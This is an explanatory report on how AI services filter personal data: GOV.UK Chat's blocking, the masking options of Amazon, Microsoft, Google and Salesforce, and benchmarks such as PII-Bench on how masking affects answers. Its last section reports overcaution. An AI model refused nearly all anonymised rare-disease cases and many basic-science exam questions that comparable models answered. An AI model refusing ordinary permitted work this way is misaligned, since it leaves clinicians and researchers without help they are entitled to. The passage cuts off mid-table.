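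The Government Digital Service does not say what share of questions the filter rejects for personal data in the record, the pilot results, the launch announcement or *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), an August post about how the team explains the assistant to new users. It did count 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 50 questions, and the guardrails stopped all of them. A similar count of questions rejected for personal data would show how often the filter blocks ordinary users.

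Not storing rejected questions protects the people who wrote them, but the team then can't check which ones were legitimate. A tally would avoid most of this problem. The system could record that a card pattern had matched, for instance, without keeping the number or the question. If card matches were common in an assistant that takes no payments, many would probably be reference numbers.

Without a count, only a rough range is possible. If 0.7% of questions contained an identifier, as in the donated ChatGPT histories, the first 15,000 questions would have included about 105. At the 4% used in the earlier invented example, they would have included 600. The instruction not to enter personal data should lower the true number, but people's habit of quoting reference numbers to government offices should raise it.

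### Masking by hand

Comments on the team's own blog posts suggest that the habit of sharing personal details is strong. In December 2025, the Government Digital Service (2025) published a post setting out its plans for the assistant. Members of the public left 19 comments, most of them asking for help with their own affairs. Staff edited five to remove personal information or a reference number, and replied to all five. One person who wanted to cancel a visa application and get a fee back had included the reference number. Staff deleted it and linked to the right contact page. They also sent links in reply to two of the other edited comments, and in the remaining two cases asked which service the person meant. People who leave a personal request under a blog post may not be typical of those who use the app, so five in 19 is not an estimate of the assistant's block rate.

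A comment on the launch announcement is still understandable without its numbers. The writer could not link an electronic visa to their online immigration account. The passport number and visa application number are blank, although the page doesn't show who blanked them. The writer says they filled in the form and sent the required information, but the link still doesn't work, and asks whether they need to send more documents. An assistant could explain the linking process from that text. If either number had matched one of the patterns in GOV.UK Chat, the filter would have rejected the whole message. Masking the numbers would have let the assistant answer only part of the message, because the writer also asked someone to check the application, which requires the application number.

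GOV.UK's developers already have software that does this kind of masking. *Stripping Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, a page of their documentation marked as possibly out of date, describes a module that replaces an email address with "[email]" and a National Insurance number, the British counterpart of a social security number, with "[ni number]". It can also mask dates and postcodes, but the developers left those options off by default because false positives were more likely. A false positive in that module removes only a word or number, while one in GOV.UK Chat blocks the user's whole question.

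### The designers' case, and where it ends

The team mainly argues that people don't need to give identifiers to use the assistant. It answers only from public guidance and cannot open anyone's tax account or visa file, so a reference number wouldn't change the answer. The 11 questions in the press release contain no identifiers, and neither do the questions LITRG quotes from its test. People who need to discuss a particular case can still use a helpline.

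This is a good reason not to collect identifiers, but a weaker reason to reject the question, since masking them would serve the same purpose. A better argument for blocking is that the patterns miss a lot of personal information. Someone who types a phone number may well have typed their name and address too, and masking only the phone number would leave those in the database for a year. Rejecting the message keeps all of it out, unless the user deletes the phone number and resends the rest.

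The argument also depends on the assistant staying as limited as it is now. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the assistant doesn't offer. The team plans to eventually transfer these users to the right department's support staff within the same chat. It is also exploring simple transactions and transfers to departments' own AI agents. According to the Government Digital Service's roadmap, experiments with agents that complete tasks began in March 2026, starting with career help for 16- to 24-year-olds.

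An adviser usually needs a reference number or similar detail to find a case. If the present filter checked every message after a handover, it would stop users from giving the adviser a phone number, an email address or a 16-digit reference. One Login might eventually identify people without any typing. But the assistant doesn't require users to verify their identity, and when LITRG updated its article in June 2026, nearly everyone still needed a different account for online tax services. For now, someone with a tax problem would still have to type their reference number.

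## Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce: block, mask or let through

The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat itself, so it could decide what its filter rejects. Other organisations buy a filter from the company that supplies their AI software, and that company decides which kinds of personal data the filter recognises, whether it checks the question or the answer, and what can happen after a match. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce have made quite different choices.

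| Product | Text it checks | What it can do after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Users' messages and the model's answers | Block, mask or only report the match |
| Microsoft Purview, for the Copilot assistant | What employees type | Block, or answer without a web search |
| Microsoft Foundry's personal-data filter | The model's answers | Block or only flag |
| Google Gemini's built-in filter | The model's answers | Block |
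| Google Model Armor, an optional extra | Users' messages and the model's answers | Block |
| Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer | Prompts, except those from AI agents | Mask, then restore the original |

### Amazon counts an age as personal data

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service for running language models, and Guardrails is its set of filters. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 types of personal data that a trained model can recognise, from names and passwords to British tax references. Administrators can add their own patterns, such as one for booking numbers. For each type, they choose whether to block the message, mask the item or take no action. The last option, called NONE in the settings, lets the text through and reports the match to the organisation's application. Administrators can also set different actions for messages and answers,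 so a service could accept a phone number in a question but mask any in the reply.

One of the 31 types is AGE, which Amazon illustrates with the phrase "I am 40 years old". A medical service that set this type to block would reject every patient whose age the filter recognised. That could be a lot of people, since an age, gender or job given as context was the most common kind of health information that Zaman and Hoque found in ChatGPT histories. An administrator could easily make this mistake, because the settings page lets them add all the types at once and apply one action to them.

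Amazon defines an age as a quantity with a unit of time, so "I'm 58" in the insurance message might pass where "I'm 58 years old" would not. The mention of multiple sclerosis would pass either way, because Amazon's list has no type for health conditions. If an organisation blocked everything on the list to protect its patients, the filter would therefore reject messages for including an age but not for including a diagnosis.

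AWS suggests blocking for services that answer general questions from public documents, such as GOV.UK Chat, and masking for jobs such as summarising customer service calls. But GOV.UK Chat could mask instead, and so could most services like it.

The organisation writes the notice that a blocked user sees, and the settings have one text for all blocked messages, so a patient can't tell whether their age, their name or a number was the cause. Guardrails can give the organisation the exact words that matched, so a developer could name the cause in the notice with little extra work.

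Amazon also warns that the detector works less well on single words and short phrases. OpenAI found the same weakness with phone numbers when it tested its own detector. People often answer chatbots in short phrases. If a chatbot asks for a member number and the user types only sixteen digits, the filter has little context for identifying the number unless the application also sends it the earlier messages.

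### Refused but still recorded

An organisation using Bedrock can switch on invocation logs, which record the requests sent to a model. According to AWS, these logs always contain the original message, even if the guardrail blocked or masked it. The service could refuse to answer the person with multiple sclerosis and still keep the diagnosis and the member number. That is worse for the sender than GOV.UK Chat, which saves a question only after it has passed the filter. Amazon has a feature that masks personal data in logs, but the organisation has to set it up separately.

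The filter also doesn't check what the model sends to tools (other software it can call, such as a claims database) or what the tools send back. In a chatbot that looks up insurance claims, the filter could mask the number a customer types but let the company's whole file on that customer reach the model unmasked.

The NONE setting is probably the best place to start. An organisation could run the filter in this mode for a few weeks to learn how many messages each type matches before it blocks anyone. GOV.UK Chat has not published this count. The organisation would have to handle the reports carefully, because they contain the matched text.

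### Employees who ask Copilot about themselves

Microsoft sells an input filter for Copilot, its assistant for office work, as part of its Purview compliance software. Microsoft's roadmap listed the filter's general release for the end of March 2026. An employer picks which data types to block, such as card numbers or social security numbers, and can add its own terms, such as the code name of a secret merger. If an employee types any of these, Copilot doesn't answer or search the company's files or the web. According to Microsoft's announcement, the ready-made policy starts in simulation mode so administrators can see what it would have blocked.

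Employers have good reason to want this filter, because employees may paste in other people's data, such as a customer's bank details. But it will also stop an employee who types their own social security number while asking about a tax form. Matches also alert the security team to the type of data and the context of the attempt. If the alert includes enough context, it could reveal an employee's private debt to their employer when the employee asks Copilot about it.

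Two of the settings would make such blocks rarer. Microsoft offers a milder action that only stops the web search, so Copilot can still answer from the company's own data. This is enough if the employer is mainly worried about information leaving the company. Administrators can also set how many matches a rule needs. A rule that needed ten would stop a pasted customer list but let through a single card number, whether it was the employee's own or a customer's.

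The filter scans only typed text, not files that users upload with a prompt. The employee with the tax question could upload the form with the number on it, and someone else could upload a spreadsheet of customers, so the filter is better at catching careless typing than at stopping deliberate misuse.

The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) warns that loosely written patterns will cause "an avalanche of false positives" in prompts, because people write prompts less carefully than documents. It recommends first testing any custom pattern on an organisation's last 1,000 Copilot prompts. The warning is plausible, but neither the magazine nor Microsoft's announcement gives a measured rate of false positives.

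### Google's filter and users' own documents

Google's built-in filter for its Gemini models screens the model's answers. In *Disable Gemini SPII*, an undated post on Google Cloud's community forum, a developer describes an application that lets people extract information from their documents. When a user asked for something like a social security number, Gemini stopped with the code SPII, which stands for sensitive personally identifiable information. The developer could not switch the filter off and argued that people should be able to extract data from their own documents.

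This is an output filter, so Google's servers and the model had already received the document, including the number, when the filter acted. The filter withheld the number only from the user who had supplied it. The forum's support staff treated the problem as specific to the developer and suggested a support ticket. The thread ends with the developer publishing code that anyone could use to reproduce the error, and suspecting that a setting for structured output might be involved. The thread is good evidence that the filter stopped this kind of request, but one application can't show how often that happens.

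The filter still exists. A July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists it, for responses only, among the filters that customers cannot configure. When it finds a match, the customer gets an empty answer and the SPII code. Customers can adjust Gemini's filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, which are off by default on recent models. The SPII entry doesn't specify which data the filter flags, so Google may have narrowed it since the complaint. Finding out would require rerunning the developer's test.

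Google has a case for a fixed filter. A model might repeat a number from its training data or from someone else's file, and Google can't tell whether the person asking owns the document. Someone with a folder of stolen tax forms could use the developer's application to extract the numbers. The filter wouldn't slow that person down much, though, because they could use ordinary text-recognition software and search the output for nine-digit numbers. Honest users of a general document tool also lose the feature, and they may not be able to replace it so easily.

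A later complaint suggests that Gemini may also filter what people send. In *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer described sending a photo of a product order that showed a name, an address, a phone number and a tax number. Gemini returned no text, only the code OTHER. The request worked when the developer painted over the sensitive details and tried again, which points strongly to the personal data as the cause. A reply that appeared to come from Google said that fixed filters automatically block certain inputs, including those with personal data.

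The error doesn't fit that explanation well. According to Google Cloud, a blocked prompt returns feedback on the prompt and no candidate answer, while a blocked response returns an empty candidate and a reason for stopping. The developer received an empty candidate and a reason, which suggests that the filter blocked the response. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Google wrote that description for its cloud platform and the developer was accessing Gemini another way.

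In another thread, *Receiving high volume of block_reason*, a developer extracting names and dates from documents did see signs of a blocked prompt. The only reason given was again OTHER, and the staff member who replied just passed the problem on. Google's list of reasons for rejecting prompts has no entry for personal data, so if Google does filter prompts for personal data, its customers have no documented way to tell.

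Customers who want a filter they can control can add Model Armor, which screens both prompts and responses, as described in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Its basic setting covers card numbers, American social security and taxpayer numbers, financial account numbers and Google's own access credentials, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. That list is much shorter than Amazon's and omits ages and names. Model Armor can't mask data in the Agent Platform integration, and it doesn't in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, which blocks any response that triggers the sensitive-data filters, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. A buyer who wanted to mask a member number and answer the rest of the question would have to arrange the masking separately.

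### Microsoft and the missing phone numbers

A complaint about Microsoft shows how hard it can be to tell whether a filter is to blame. In December 2025, Rehman asked for help on the company's support forum in a post titled *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* (Rehman, 2025). Rehman's bots ran on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, and handled customers' phone numbers. Rehman wrote that some of these inputs had been blocked or changed, so emails arrived without the conversation transcript and text messages contained wrong or default values. A forum moderator replied within an hour that Microsoft's default content filters were the cause and recommended adjusting their severity levels. Rehman accepted the answer.

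The diagnosis is doubtful. Microsoft's default filters for text models cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, attempts to trick the model, and copyrighted text or code, none of which concerns phone numbers. The filters also reject requests or cut off answers rather than rewrite them, so they would not directly explain the changed values. A fault in the code that copies the number from the conversation into the text message could produce the same symptoms.

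When a default filter blocks something, the error names the category. Such an error would have helped a lot to settle the question, but Rehman's post doesn't include one. Eleven days later, Rehman replaced a follow-up comment with "Removed — no longer applicable", so the problem may have gone away, but the thread gives no reason.

Microsoft does have a personal-data filter for these models, but customers have to add it themselves. Microsoft says the filter scans the model's output, and customers can set it for each type of data to either flag personal data in the answer or block the entire answer. If Rehman's company had set it to block phone numbers, the filter would have blocked any reply in which the bot repeated a customer's number to confirm it. That might explain a missing transcript, but Rehman blamed the defaults and said that customers' messages set off the filter.

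For ordinary models, then, a person can type their phone number without triggering this filter, as long as the answer doesn't repeat it. It is less clear what happens with agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. According to Microsoft's June 2026 overview of its guardrails, the personal-data check is a preview feature that can flag or block personal data for models, but can only block it for agents. A Microsoft product page also mentions blocking personal data at several stages of an agent's work, starting with the user's input. If that is accurate, the filter could block a customer who gives an agent their phone number to book an appointment.

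### How Salesforce masks a name and puts it back

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records. Its Einstein Trust Layer sits between that software and the language models, and can mask a sensitive detail before it reaches the model and restore it in the response. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two ways of finding these details. One looks for patterns, such as the digits of a social security number. The other checks whether the company has classified a database field as sensitive, and if so, the software masks its contents whatever they look like. This second method avoids much of the guesswork, but it works only for data from the company's records, not for what a person types into a chat.

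Suppose an insurer uses the system to draft a letter to a customer named Jim. The software replaces his name with the placeholder <Person_0>, a label that appears in *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a Salesforce training course for its customers. It sends the masked text to the model, which never receives the name and writes a letter to <Person_0>. The software then swaps the placeholder for "Jim" before anyone at the insurer sees the letter.

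Amazon's filter masks data with labels that give only the type of data, so two people in one message could both become {NAME}. Amazon's instructions don't describe how to restore the originals, but a developer could build that step from the matched text that the filter reports.

Restoring masked text in the finished answer doesn't help if the model needed that text to write the answer. Salesforce's course gives two examples. In one, a user asks how to download an Amazon app, and the software masks "Amazon" because it is a company name. The model can't help, because the masked request doesn't identify the app. In the other, a user asks for a summary of a sales order whose ten-digit number looks like an American phone number. The software masks the number, and the summary may be wrong. A better detector could avoid this second error, but in the first example the software masked a company name,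 as its settings required.

### Why Salesforce switched masking off for its agents

Salesforce no longer masks data for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. It gives three reasons in *LLM Data Masking*: masking adds delay, it interferes with the agent's planning and actions, and many customers reported less accurate answers when it was on.

The delay matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent may call a model many times during one task. Salesforce doesn't say how long its masking takes, but Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text. Ten such checks in a row would add between half a second and a second to a task.

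Masking is a harder problem when an agent has to plan. Salesforce's example is an agent that must look up a customer's record and list similar accounts. Restoring the details in the final answer doesn't help, because the agent needs them earlier. A database search for <Person_0> will find nothing. Software could fix the lookup by putting the real name back before each search, but the model would still have to judge which accounts are similar without seeing the details that make them similar.

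The explanation is plausible, but Salesforce published no measurements to support it. It doesn't say how many customers complained, how far accuracy fell or which masked details caused the trouble. The last omission matters most because an agent may well need a company's name or location to make a plan, but it rarely needs a card number. Salesforce doesn't explain why it turned off masking entirely instead of keeping it for a few identifiers like card numbers.

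Masking still works in other Salesforce features, such as suggested replies for customer service staff, so whether a customer's name is masked depends on which feature handles it. Within one feature, it can also depend on who runs the prompt. Salesforce masks the data in a saved prompt template when staff run it. When an AI agent runs the template, masking is off, according to Atlan, a data-management company that cites Salesforce's help pages.

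Salesforce's training material, as it stood in May 2026, describes masking as "currently disabled" for AI agents. But Härtfelder's *Salesforce: Trust in AI agents is good, control is better*, an article about AI agents for the German technology site heise, reports that the Trust Layer removes personal data before passing text to outside models.

### Zero retention in place of a filter

For agents, Salesforce relies mainly on zero-retention agreements with the large model providers, which forbid them to keep the data they receive or train on it. Companies can also restrict which records an agent may open and what it may do with them. In *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce announced plans to host models inside its own network, beginning with Anthropic's Claude, so that customers' data would not leave that network.

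These measures suit people who share their own sensitive information much better than a filter does. The model can use the age, the diagnosis and the member number, and an agent can look up the claim. No one has to guess which words to delete. A provider that keeps nothing also has no stored conversations for an intruder to steal or a court to demand.

They do depend more on trust. An organisation can check the outgoing text to confirm that a number has been masked, but it can't inspect a provider's servers to confirm that a message has been deleted, and the person who wrote the message is even less able to. Hosting the model inside Salesforce's network removes one outside company, but the customer still has to trust Salesforce.

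Some organisations may not be free to choose this route. Salesforce tells customers in its training course that they may want to keep sensitive data from a model even with zero retention, because some data-handling rules restrict what they may expose to it. It names the European data protection regulation and the card industry's security standard as examples to check. Masking is a simpler solution for card numbers than for a diagnosis that the answer depends on.

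A zero-retention agreement also binds only the model provider, so it doesn't limit what the company running the agent keeps. Salesforce's main product stores customer records. If someone tells an insurer's AI agent about their multiple sclerosis, they may get a full answer and the model provider may delete the message straight away, but the insurer can keep a copy for as long as its own rules and the law allow.

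## PII-Bench: what hiding personal details does to the answer

Salesforce switched off masking for its AI agents partly because customers reported less accurate answers, but it published no figures. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured such a loss by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o questions in three forms: with every personal detail visible, with every detail masked, and with only the details the question didn't require masked. Masking everything roughly halved the score for answer quality, while masking only the unnecessary details lowered it by about a tenth.

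PII-Bench formally defines a prompt as having two parts, a description of one or more people and a question. E is the set of all personal details in the description, and E_q is the smallest subset of E that is enough to answer the question. The system should mask every detail in E that is not in E_q and pass the rest to the model.

Take this invented message:

> My name is Margaret Ellis, I'm 82 and I live at 14 Orchard Lane. I have chronic kidney disease, my last creatinine was 150, and I take 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation. Is that dose right for me?

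Apixaban prevents blood clots, and creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function. For people with atrial fibrillation, the standard dose drops to 2.5 mg twice a day if they meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of at least 133 micromoles per litre. Margaret meets two, so her dose looks too high and she should check it with her doctor. E_q contains her age, her kidney disease and test result, her heart condition, and the medicine and its dose, while E minus E_q contains only her name and address.

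If the system masked only those two, the model could still give the right answer. If it masked everything, the model would see an unnamed medicine for an unnamed condition in someone of unknown age, and could do little more than suggest asking a pharmacist.

### The 2,842 prompts

Shen and colleagues generated the test prompts with software. They used simple rules to create personal details with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, and a version of GPT-4 to write less regular ones, such as addresses. For each description, they drew one to three details at random and had the model write a question that required them. Five annotators and the researchers then checked the results.

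| Part | Prompts | People per prompt | Personal details | Details the question requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-person | 1,214 | 1 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Multi-person | 1,228 | 2 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Hard | 200 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Crowded | 200 | 7.5 | 51.1 | 5.8 |

All figures except the prompt counts are averages. The hard part of the benchmark contains especially long or dense prompts from the first two parts. Each crowded prompt combines five descriptions and asks about three of them.

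For a human baseline, 25 graduate students with experience in privacy research worked through 500 of the prompts, five students to each prompt. PII-Bench scores people and models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The students scored 0.95 at picking out the relevant details in single-person prompts and 0.92 in multi-person ones.

### Half the quality, or nearly all of it

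PII-Bench compared the three strategies by having GPT-4o answer from each version of 200 descriptions. It scored the answers from masked descriptions on how closely they matched the answers from unmasked ones, combining a numerical measure of similarity in meaning with ratings from a Claude model.

| Strategy | Personal details hidden | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0% | 1.00 |
| Mask everything | 100% | 0.52 |
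| Mask only what the question does not require | 83% | 0.89 |

The unmasked answer is the standard of comparison, so it scores 1.00 by definition. A different but equally good answer would lose points, so 0.52 does not mean that half the answers were wrong.

The 83% is close to the share of details the questions didn't require, about 81% across the two main parts. The last row therefore probably shows what selective masking achieves when nearly all relevance decisions are right, and none of the models in the study made those decisions that well.

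Shen and colleagues also averaged privacy and quality, which gave 0.50, 0.76 and 0.86. Weighting the two equally is arbitrary, but selective masking scores highest as long as privacy's weight is between roughly 12% and 69%. The experiment did not test blocking, which would hide as much as full masking but score zero for answer quality.

The privacy score treats a name and a job title as equally revealing, so it is a poor guide to whether the remaining 17% could identify someone. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested text that identifies people only by their circumstances, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. A small language model judged that 19 of 20 examples still identified the person or organisation after masking, the same number as before. The sample is tiny, but selective masking does have this problem because it deliberately keeps the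 facts that make someone's situation unusual.

### Why relevance is harder than detection

A detector can find most personal details from the text alone. The "82" in "I'm 82" is an age whatever the question is. Whether the age matters depends on the dosing rule for apixaban, which isn't in the message. A system that didn't know the rule could reasonably mask the age, so judging relevance takes much of the same knowledge as answering the question.

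The scores for single-person prompts show the gap:

| | Finding details | Finding them with the right type and person | Judging relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | – | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The relevance scores are each model's best across several ways of prompting it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.63. Its score rose to 0.84 when it was given a list of the details to choose from, so part of the difficulty is finding and judging details at the same time. Shen and colleagues doubt that such lists would be available in practice, but a service could get most of the list by running a detector first.

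F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes. Margaret loses some privacy if the system wrongly keeps her address, but she may go on taking twice the recommended dose if it wrongly masks her age.

### Several people in one prompt

Suppose Margaret's daughter asks the question instead, and mentions that she is 55 and her father is 79. The message now contains three ages, and only Margaret's, 82, affects the dose. A system that mistook 79 for the patient's age could mask the 82. The model might then conclude that the full dose was right, because a 79-year-old with the same creatinine meets only one of the three conditions.

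Models made many more mistakes of this general kind in the crowded prompts. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.95 for finding the details in those prompts, but only 0.66 when it also had to identify their type and the person they belonged to. On single-person prompts, it scored 0.92 and 0.90. Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gap to trouble classifying the details. Confusion about whose details they were seems at least as likely, since the crowded prompts use the same types of data but describe many more people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped much less on the crowded prompts, to 0.91 when it also had to identify the type and the person.

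GPT-4o's performance fell from 0.85 to 0.52 once prompts described more than five people. It also dropped sharply once prompts exceeded 33 details or 3,000 characters. Prompts about many people tend to be long and full of details, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of people. GPT-4o's best score was 0.46 on the hard prompts and 0.67 on the crowded ones, even though the hard prompts describe far fewer people. This suggests that length and density matter a great deal.

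Relevance to the question also doesn't determine whose privacy is at stake. *ReCoPII* (2026), a study of masking in long Korean documents, gives the example of a contract that contains the other party's phone number, which is personal even though it has nothing to do with the author. Of its 1,857 documents, 703 contained at least two names that needed masking. The PII-Bench rule would keep anyone's details if the question required them, so relevance can be only one of several tests.

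### Invented profiles and older models

PII-Bench is better evidence for the value of selective masking than for how well current systems can do it. It tested models from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Its profiles are synthetic. The team also tried 100 questions about the public profiles of 20 AI researchers and got similar results, but those questions were about careers, research and start-ups.

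The questions may also be too easy. Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026), in *CAPID*, object that PII-Bench covers only the job domain and that its questions refer explicitly to the details they require. Shen and colleagues list medical, legal and financial consultations among their example scenarios, but acknowledge that the benchmark needs to expand into areas such as medical records. The objection about explicit references is more serious, because the software chose the relevant details first and wrote the question around them, whereas Margaret may not know that turning 80 affects her dose.

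Ponomarenko and colleagues tried to remove such hints from their synthetic questions. They also tested 150 excerpts from Reddit forums where people write about jobs, personal troubles or moving abroad. They kept the users' own questions for 50 excerpts and wrote new ones for the rest. GPT-4 answered each question twice, once with all detected personal details masked and once with only the apparently irrelevant ones masked. Two judge models, which also saw the original text, compared the answers. GPT-4 preferred the answer from the selectively masked text in 80% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 79%.

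That result supports the main finding of PII-Bench on real people's writing, though it doesn't show how either answer compares with an unmasked one. Agyemang and colleagues made that comparison for ordinary masking, and their judges preferred the unmasked answer 75% to 80% of the time. The study used small models and no more than 50 prompts per comparison.

In the *CAPID* dataset, 56% of health details were relevant to the question, compared with 26% of ages, 1% of names and none of the identification codes. This fits the idea that a service can usually mask identifiers without harming the answer. But the researchers never chose names or codes as the details a question should depend on, so those two low figures partly reflect how they built the dataset.

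### Masking on the user's own device

A relevance filter on the user's device would keep the masked details from the provider, but only if a small model can do the filtering. In PII-Bench, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did badly.

Training helps a lot. Ponomarenko and colleagues trained two small Llama models on about 2,100 examples. On the Reddit excerpts, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified the relevance of 80% of the details it had found, and the 3-billion version 72%. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model without this training, was correct for 69%. Even the 8-billion-parameter model would mask about one in five of the details the answer depended on.

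Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that can favour either answer quality or privacy. When it favoured quality, a judge rated 87% of the answers at least as good as those given without masking. When it favoured privacy, about 40% of the sensitive statements still got through. Small models can miss even obvious identifiers. In examples from *P2Skill* (2026), which pairs a local model with one in the cloud, a 3-billion-parameter model left a name in one request and the last four digits of a card in another.

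### Tests on medical and legal text

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from 11 standard tests, with and without masking personal details. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, masking lowered every model's score by between 3 and 7 percentage points. GPT-4o mini fell from 88% to 83%. The models are older, and part of the loss came from detection errors. In one question about an infertile man, the masking software replaced three of the four possible answers, all types of protein, with product labels.

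Language models that do the masking can cause similar damage. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) documents edits that removed doses from clinical notes, or the word "stop" from "stop smoking". *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* reports that smaller language models often removed too much or made up text in a test on 3,650 records from a British hospital group.

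The choice of label also affects performance. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each person or place had its own numbered label, 0.58 with plain category labels such as [CITY], and 0.52 when every item became [REDACTED]. This favours numbered placeholders like Salesforce's over Amazon's {NAME}, at least when a prompt mentions several people. But numbering the labels doesn't help if the answer depends on the hidden value. When Deußer and colleagues masked two exchange rates, $1.36 and $1.40, a model's answer changed from the correct one, that the euro had risen, to the wrong one, that it had fallen. Telling models that the text was masked made no clear difference in the three tests where the team tried it.

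Two other studies found that masking reduced performance much less. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained software to predict from case documents whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Masking lowered the scores by at most three points, although the documents contained about 86 names, dates and similar items on average. Masking also made little difference in most of their tests on sorting doctors' remarks by purpose. But neither task involves giving advice. In one of their examples, the masking software replaced "54-year-old" with "[DATE]". A program can still classify that remark as a description of a patient, but it couldn't calculate a dose that depends on age.

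In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the most heavily masked version of each prompt that still produced an acceptable answer. With GPT-5, they could remove 86% of the personal details in everyday prompts and make another 9% vaguer. On multiple-choice medical and legal questions, they could remove 97%.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the MedQA losses, because Zhou and colleagues used only medical and legal questions that all nine of their models, including a very small one, had answered correctly five times in a row. This would have excluded many of the difficult cases in which one detail about the patient decides the answer. The answer options also provide clues that someone asking about their own medicine doesn't have. The study is better evidence that people often share more than the answer requires.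 It also shows that newer models are still poor at identifying which details are relevant. When asked to choose what to hide, even GPT-5 often revealed more than the search had found necessary.

### Vaguer facts and invented ones

A service could make a detail less precise instead of deleting it. For example, changing Margaret's age from 82 to "over 80" reveals less and leads to the same dose, but "elderly" would be too vague. Choosing the right level of detail again requires knowing the dosing rule.

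Another option is to replace the real value with an invented one, which keeps the sentence natural. Liu and colleagues compared this with deletion in 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, and used a scoring model to rate the answers. When users wanted a personal or sympathetic conversation, an invented health detail worked slightly better than none. When they wanted a specific task done, it was far worse, because the model based its answer on a false fact. If the service changed Margaret's age to 67, the model could confidently tell her that 5 mg was the right dose, whereas if it deleted the age, the model could at least ask for it.

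## Claude Fable 5: medical case descriptions refused

A message with every identifier masked can still be refused, because some services also use topic classifiers, which are models that flag messages by subject. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model. It put a topic classifier on the model to stop people from using it for dangerous biology. The next month, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 descriptions of patients with rare diseases. Each description was a list of symptoms with no name, number or address.

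### Eight sets of medical questions

The researchers compared Fable 5 with two of its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and with OpenAI's GPT-5. They used eight benchmarks totaling 6,845 questions, four with text only and four that included images such as scans. Software checked the answers against fixed keys, so no language model judged them. The researchers also counted refusals separately from wrong answers, which many evaluations don't do.

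| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | American medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Findings of research papers | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |

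These refusals add up to the study's total of 1,945, so Fable 5 refused nothing in the other two benchmarks, which are both about radiology images. The other three models refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4% of the questions in any text benchmark.

Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals were counted as wrong answers, while the other three models scored 94% to 96%. It got 96.6% of the questions it answered right. Difficulty doesn't explain most of the refusals, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

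Fable 5 mainly refused questions about basic science. Questions from Step 1, the preclinical part of the licensing exam, made up 92% of the MedQA questions it refused but 45% of those it answered. By those shares, it refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and only 3% of the more clinical ones. The split was similar for MedXpertQA's image questions, where many of the refused questions described a patient's case but tested basic science, such as the structure of an antibody or the electrical activity of the heart.

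That makes the RareBench result harder to explain, because diagnosing a patient is clinical work. The prompt told Fable 5 to act as a decision support system for a specialist physician, listed the symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diseases. To test whether the assigned role was causing the refusals, the researchers sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a plainer introduction, "A patient has the following clinical features". Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

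Claude Fable 5 put the correct disease first in 39% of the 104 cases it now answered. The other models did so in 21% to 28% of cases, but that was across the whole benchmark, and the 104 cases may have been easier than average.

### Refusal rates from the wrong run

Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations for the rare-disease refusals and found the most support for the type of disease. Their evidence is the refusal rates for the four collections of cases that make up the benchmark. They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but the rates must come from the reworded run, because the four groups contain 1,115 cases, not 1,122, and the percentages work out to 1,011 refusals.

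| Collection | Cases sent again | Refused again | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
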